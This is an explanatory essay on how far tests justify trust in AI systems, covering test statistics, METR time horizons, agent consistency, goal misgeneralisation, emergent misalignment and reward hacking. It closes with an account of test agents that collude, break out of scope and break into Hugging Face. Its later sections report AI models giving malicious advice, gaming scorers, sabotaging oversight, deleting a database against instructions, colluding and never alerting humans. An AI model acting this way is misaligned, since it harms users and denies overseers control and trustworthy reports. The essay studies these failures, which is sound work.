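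A classifier can pass every test and still have a high error rate in use. Suppose that 0.3% of the scans available for testing come from portable scanners, and that the classifier gets all of these wrong and all others right. A random sample of 1,000 scans has about a 5% chance of including no portable ones, in which case the classifier passes every test. If a ward then uses it where 15% of scans are portable, it will get 15% of scans wrong.

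For a kind of case that never occurred in testing, p_test is zero and the test results give no bound on the failure rate. The hospital can still bound the overall failure rate if it knows how common such cases are. If 2% of its scans come from an untested type of scanner and the rest match the test conditions, the overall failure rate is at most about 2.3%, although the rate for patients scanned on the untested type could be 100%.

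More tests from the old source would lower the 0.3% but would not show how well the classifier performs with the new scanner. To justify relying on it there, the hospital could appeal to how the classifier works, to a record from similar conditions, or to other safeguards that would catch its mistakes.

### Evidence of the right mechanism

The best reason to ask how a system works is that the answer can cover cases nobody has tested. A programmer can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order. Such proofs are rarely possible for neural networks, but weaker evidence about their methods also helps. In the grid-puzzle study by Beger and colleagues, o3 was far more likely to get the new grid right when its rule used the intended concept than when the rule merely fitted the examples.

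Beger and colleagues argue that AI systems need to grasp human abstractions to generalise and explain themselves in ways people understand. They make an exception for work such as finding new patterns in protein sequences, where an unfamiliar method may be an advantage.

People can understand part of a mechanism and still be wrong about its overall effect. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs also had other effects, and when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of them with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs. Similarly, researchers who have identified a few attention heads in a model with thousands can still be wrong about how the whole model behaves.

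The philosopher Daniel Steel describes another problem, the extrapolator's circle, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To apply a finding about mice to people, researchers have to know that the mechanism works the same way in people, but learning this seems to require the studies on people they hoped to avoid. Steel's solution is to compare only the stages at which mice and people are likely to differ. Someone who has found a mechanism in a network could likewise check it on the inputs most likely to disrupt it, which would take far fewer tests than testing the network without knowing the mechanism.

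### A measured record

Others hold that a good record under stated conditions is enough to justify reliance. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer can explain why it is reliable. The ethicist Alex John London makes a related argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful measurement of accuracy can be a better guide than an explanation. The case of the heart drugs supports his argument, since a trial exposed the mistake.

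The main difficulty is deciding what kind of case a test record covers. Philosophers call this the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out in 1998. The same scan can be described as a chest X-ray, a chest X-ray from a particular hospital, or a chest X-ray from a portable scanner. A classifier may be reliable under one of these descriptions and unreliable under another, and we can't tell from its average score which description matters.

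Test results are a better guide to later use for medicines than for language models. Regulators approve a drug for a particular condition at a particular dose, patients' bodies have much in common, and a pill's chemistry stays the same from year to year. People can ask a language model almost anything, and its developer may replace the model or change the software around it at any time, in which case the earlier results describe a different system. Test results are most convincing for a fixed version of a system with one narrow job, especially if someone keeps checking that the inputs still resemble those in the tests.

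### Checks around the network

A third view places trust in the whole system instead of the network. The engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a system, not of its separate parts. An unreliable network can be acceptable if something else catches its errors, even if nobody understands or improves the network itself. If a network is wrong 2% of the time and a check misses 10% of those errors, only 0.2% of the results will be undetected errors.

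However, the 10% has to be the miss rate for the errors this network makes. A second model trained on similar text may misread a sentence the same way the first did. If it misses half of the first model's errors, 1% of the results will be wrong instead of 0.2%. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

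The check is often a person who reads the output before acting on it. When their time is limited, they have to decide which answers to doubt, and there is evidence that people aren't very good at this.

### Where people expect models to succeed

People choose what to use a general-purpose model for, so their beliefs about it affect the mix of cases it receives. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how a better model can do worse as a result. It compares two hypothetical models that can do all arithmetic. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the more basic single-variable kind.

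Someone who sees the more capable model do well may trust it with all three kinds of question. If they ask equal numbers of each, a third of its answers will be wrong. Someone who realises that the limited model can only do arithmetic will ask it nothing else, and get no wrong answers.

To learn how these beliefs form, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks, and trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. They used its predictions to compare people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models.

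When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. Vafa and colleagues then weighted wrong answers heavily, to suit a user who acts only when at least 99% sure. GPT-4 now scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

That conclusion rests on a very small gap, which may be chance, since the researchers estimated each score from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score also adjusts for how many wrong answers a model gave, and with such heavy weighting it almost equals the average doubt people were predicted to have about the questions the model got wrong. GPT-4 could therefore have the lowest score and still make the fewest mistakes in use. The more striking result is that this doubt was only 38% or 39% for all eight models,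 which means that people would on average have put the chance of a right answer at about 61% on questions the models got wrong.

Some of these expectations were reasonable. A version of Llama 2 correctly tracked football players as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical question. People who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right, as they would have with a person. They assumed the model was systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

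### Errors on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a range of questions easy enough that users could rely on the models' answers. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They used 15 wordings for each task and rated each question's difficulty by how often people expected an average person to get it wrong.

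Questions that people thought hard were generally harder for the models too, so people could partly predict where the models would fail. But the models made mistakes even on the easiest questions, with few exceptions, such as GPT-4 on science. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", though they may succeed when the user types "3913 + 92 =".

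The models had also become less likely to decline a question. Early ones often produced something that was plainly not an answer, which at least alerted the user. Models trained further to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but also more wrong answers that looked plausible. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to check the outputs often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could tell were difficult. They did much better with easy additions and with many of the anagrams, which can be checked by comparing the letters even when they are hard to solve.

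Most of the people in this study weren't experts, and none of the models used tools or long reasoning. In a later document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because they chose the examples, the collection doesn't show how common the problems were.

*The Shared Word* (2026) tests models more systematically, using 200 Dutch word puzzles. It groups the puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct and reports each model's average accuracy over six orderings of the clues.

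| Correct human judgements | Puzzles | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol, highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 78.1% | 95.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 62.6% | 93.4% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 45.4% | 90.4% |
| 0 of 3 | 43 | 31.8% | 72.5% |

The newer model made far fewer mistakes on the easiest puzzles, with an error rate of 4.7% rather than 21.9%. This is a clear improvement on the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found, though it comes from a single kind of puzzle. But users still could not expect error-free answers in any group, and how hard people found a puzzle had become a weaker guide to whether the model would get it wrong. The model's accuracy varied by only about five percentage points across the three easier groups, compared with 33 for GPT-4o.

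*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a similar trend for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. A probe used the model's internal vectors to predict how difficult problems would be for the model. As the model reasoned for longer, the correlation between these predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The probe also predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did. Developers with access to a model's internal vectors might use such a probe to warn users which answers to check.

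### The same agent on the same task

An AI agent is a model combined with software that lets it take actions, such as changing a booking. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents based on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted each of 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times.

One of their measures, outcome consistency, is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time at every task. Two agents with the same success rate can have very different consistency:

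| | Solves 80% of tasks every time, and the rest never | Has an 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks solved in all five attempts | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |

Users can learn which tasks not to give the consistent agent. They cannot learn this about the inconsistent one, but if they can recognise a correct result, they can keep trying until they get one. Inconsistency therefore does much more harm when nobody can check the result.

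Rabanser and colleagues found that success rates rose much faster than overall reliability over these two years. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when a tool failed or data arrived in a different format, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

The agents had become better at estimating their overall success rate, which is called calibration. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and always says it is 80% sure is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check. For that, the agent has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The agents had generally improved at this on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks.

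Better models might become consistent anyway. An agent with a 99% chance of success at every task would have a consistency of 0.96, so a low score partly reflects that many tasks are still moderately hard for the agent. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two sets of tasks and one harness for each. Their results are good evidence that higher average success had not yet brought much consistency, but they don't show that it never will.

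A single test run can also make a system look more dependable than it is. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) describes 12 models that each ran the same automated medical-assessment task three times. Several were flawless whenever they finished but failed completely on at least one run. Someone who saw only a successful run would have ranked them among the best.

### Sixteen hours at 50%, three at 80%

The research organisation METR summarises what agents can do by the length of the tasks they complete, measured by how long a human expert takes rather than how long the agent works. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR measures this with well-specified tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

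An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was only a little over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January take people eight hours or more.

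Even 80% is too low for most work that nobody checks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer:

odds of success = (16 / *t*)^*b*,

where *t* is the task's length in hours. The odds are 1 to 1 at 16 hours, and they have to be 4 to 1 at three hours, which makes *b* about 0.83.

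| Chance of success | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | about 70 minutes |
| 95% | about 27 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and a different curve would change them. If the model instead had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, an 80% horizon of three hours would imply a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. Under either curve the 99% horizon is in minutes, while the headline figure is 16 hours.

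A horizon is also an average over very different tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent may therefore complete a company's three-hour job every time, but the company has to test it on that job to find out.

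METR lists further reasons for caution. Its human experts had little background knowledge of the tasks, so they resembled new employees more than experienced ones. Agents also do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. A colleague may still reject code that passes its tests.

### Tasks that people can check or undo

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much is lost when it fails. Suppose a task takes *W* hours by hand and an uncaught failure loses *L* hours. Using an agent without checking its work saves time on average only if its failure rate is below *W*/*L*. By the earlier rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3*L*/*W* tests without a failure. For a task that takes three hours by hand, that means about 30 tests if a failure loses 30 hours, and about 3,000 if it loses 3,000 hours.

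Checking the agent's work changes the calculation. Suppose the agent succeeds at this three-hour task 80% of the time, and someone spends 15 minutes checking each result, catches 90% of the failures, and redoes those by hand.

| Arrangement | Average cost per task |
|---|---|
| A person does the task | 3 hours |
| Agent without a check, each failure costs 30 hours | 6 hours |
| Agent with the check, each missed failure costs 30 hours | about 1.4 hours |
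| Agent with the check, each missed failure costs 3,000 hours | about 61 hours |

The same agent can therefore be worth using for one job and too risky for another. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about coding assistants, which became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the code. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but nobody should leave it to work alone.

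Averages can still mislead when some failures do much more harm than others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. A short trial will usually include only the harmless kind. Being able to undo an action limits the damage from the rare severe failure. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. With a separate backup, such a deletion means losing some hours of work instead of the data.

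People can undo a mistake only if they notice it in time, so a task whose errors are easy to reverse may still be unsafe if they are hard to see. For example, correcting a wrong figure in a report is easy, but it doesn't undo the decisions that readers have already based on it.

Checking a system's answers also produces better evidence about how reliable it will be in future. If a clinic checks the classifier's answer on each of its next 1,000 scans and finds no errors, the 0.3% bound applies to that clinic's mix of patients and scanners, as long as the mix and the classifier stay the same. When people can't find out whether an answer was right, they can use a system for years without learning its failure rate.

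## Whether trained goals and safety rules generalise

Developers train models to answer correctly and also to behave in certain ways, such as following instructions, refusing to help with harm and staying within the scope of an assigned task. They have to teach both through examples, and the examples may also fit a rule that nobody intended.

### Losing the ability, or keeping it with the wrong goal

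Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in buildings where the customer always lives on the top floor. In a new building, the robot might get stuck on the stairs, which would be a failure of ability. Or it might climb the stairs easily but leave every parcel on the top floor, even when the customer lives on another floor, because it learned the wrong goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term goal misgeneralisation for failures in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They argue that this may be more dangerous than a loss of ability, which only causes accidents, because a capable system can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes.

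Their main example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved, but it also ran straight past coins it could have collected. An agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident, and a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

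To find out what the agent was pursuing instead, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so its rule seems to have been "move right", not "go to the wall". But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so it had learned a different wrong goal from the part that chose the agent's moves.

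The reward was correct, but moving right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in every training level, much as shape and position both predicted the label in the pictures of stars and moons. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets a randomly placed one about 55.5% of the time, it would have missed the coin in only 0.9% of all training levels (2% × 44.5%), so a small penalty can be enough to favour the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. In both cases, the researchers knew which two goals to separate.

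Sometimes it isn't clear which goal is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half were useless, having learned to pursue keys as if they were the goal.

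Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. They compare how probable a system's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were not. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent that walked to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 7% for an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings, so researchers studying language models have to judge from what the models do and write.

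### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

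Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code framed as educational. The second control is more informative because the model was still learning to write insecure code, but the examples implied something different about the assistant. Giving flawed code to someone who wanted working code is careless or hostile, while writing it for a security lesson is helpful.

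The original examples therefore fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "harm the user", and the model's answers to other questions were closer to the second.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it isn't specific to code. They wrote good and bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

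| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Bad advice on one subject | Broad misalignment |
| Good advice on the same subject | No broad misalignment |
| Rewards for bad advice, with no example answers | Broad misalignment |
| Cheating on real coding tasks | More deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment |
| 200 harmless examples, after insecure code | Misalignment disappeared |

Safety training didn't prevent the effect. When the models learned from written examples, the ordinary GPT-4o became about as misaligned as a version without safety training.

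### Explanations for the spread

Wang and colleagues think the models already had a concept of a malicious character, and that the narrow training made it more active. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors down into 2.1 million features, and looked for those that had become more active after the narrow training. Ten of these controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the trained models. These interventions are better evidence than a probe could give.

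The experiment with rewards also supports their account. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer, so rewards seem unlikely to have taught the model a concept of malice from scratch. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

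Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the model's internal vectors from before the narrow training to measure how close each of 822 questions was to the training data. After the training, the model gave more evil answers to questions closer to that data. The average correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before the training. Distance made no difference when they instead instructed a model to play an evil character.

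The figure of −0.73 would probably be weaker for single questions, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result. But they also found that rewriting bad advice as code, without changing its content, substantially reduced the misalignment it caused. They then compared the direction in which each kind of training had shifted a model's vectors. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

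Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, and that they could partly predict where it would appear from a model's vectors before the narrow training. The two accounts may be compatible, since a model could have a general feature for malicious characters that becomes more active when a question resembles the training data. But Domingues and colleagues point out that the explanations rest on different models and data, and they regard the cause as an open question.

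Domingues and colleagues also question how researchers measure the effect. Many studies use fewer than about 50 questions and have another language model score the answers, so the reported rate depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off between acceptable and misaligned answers. A model may also give harmful advice by mistake because the extra training made it less competent. Their study therefore scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, on questions outside the subject of the training, and also measured competence. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect, so the questions alone are unlikely to explain it.

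Retraining on good examples may also be a less reliable fix than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few such examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A developer who retrains a model and sees the bad answers stop may only have taught it something about length.

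### When models learn to cheat in training

Developers are unlikely to train a model on insecure code by accident, but they often train models with automatic scoring. A model can learn to exploit the scoring, which is called reward hacking. For example, it might alter a test so that faulty code passes. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack in realistic training could become misaligned in other ways.

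How far the behaviour spread depended on how the prompts described the task. When the model was told during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the cheating led to much less misalignment elsewhere. Developers call this inoculation prompting. It resembles Betley's educational control, in which the prompt also made the same behaviour seem acceptable.

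*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated both results in a simple, publicly available setting, with four or five training runs for each condition. Making the tasks harder to cheat on also reduced misalignment. The researchers also tried to prevent the spread by first training the model on made-up documents meant to implant a protective belief. Tests of the model's behaviour suggested that it had acquired the belief, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned. Documents did influence the model's later learning when they taught it a new association instead of trying to override an old one. A model's ability to state a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule will govern what it learns next.

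Wang and colleagues' result on real coding tasks suggests that the spread is not inevitable. Cheating on those tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, which is serious, but not to malicious answers in general.

### A broad lesson from narrow examples

Critics usually say that neural networks generalise too little from their examples. Marcus's network, for instance, learned to copy three digits but not the fourth. Models trained on insecure code instead generalise too broadly, since the training also changes their answers about money. The educational control and inoculation prompting make it hard to argue that these models store only surface patterns, because training on the same kind of output has different effects depending on the output's apparent purpose.

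Critics can answer that a rule over variables applies equally to everything it fits, whereas what these models learn is stronger near the training data and weaker when the same content appears as code. That looks more like generalisation by similarity. But the similarity is between the model's own representations, which can be alike even for subjects as different as car repair and bank robbery. The evidence fits broad, graded abstractions, which would be unexpected if the models either learned classical rules or merely memorised.

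A model's ability to form broad abstractions makes it more trustworthy only if it forms the intended ones. If the model trained on insecure code had learned nothing beyond its examples, the damage would have been limited to programming. Safety training can also generalise too narrowly and fail on unusually worded requests.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did and the reasons they gave in their chains of thought.

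The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Their instructions made clear that other methods would not count. But the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, managed to exchange messages and looked for ways to cheat. Around 700 of them joined the attack.

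The agents mainly aimed to find out how the test would be scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected a scorer to read their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. METR analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in getting information about the scorer or access to it.

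Agents often wrote that what they were doing was out of scope, so lack of understanding doesn't explain the attack. One noted that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Agents sometimes kept to other limits. When one suggested emailing the owner of a dataset from a compromised account, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them went on to do it.

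This looks like a case where the agents' abilities generalised but they pursued the wrong goal. "Pass the test" doesn't fully describe that goal, because some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted requests from one another.

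The report is weaker evidence about generalisation than about motives, because METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. If training had rewarded agents for cheating outside their scope, they were repeating behaviour they had learned, and the reward was at fault. If training had rewarded them only for staying in scope, the behaviour would be goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, so that part of the behaviour was not new. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

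The figures on motives may also be unreliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did much of the analysis, and METR didn't have time to check its classification of motives in detail. OpenAI supplied the records, which it found by searching for signs of the message board or the break-in. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the share of board users that joined the attack is weak evidence of how an average agent would behave.

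The impossible tasks probably help explain why ordinary testing might miss such behaviour. When every task is solvable, a model that follows the rule "stay in scope" can act the same way as one that follows "stay in scope unless that means failing". A clean test record, one of the three grounds for reliance discussed earlier, therefore can't show which rule a model follows. Developers could give a model solvable and impossible versions of the same tasks in a secure environment and compare how often it leaves its scope. Nobody can currently do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated it and closed it to researchers, but GPT-5.6 Sol is still available.
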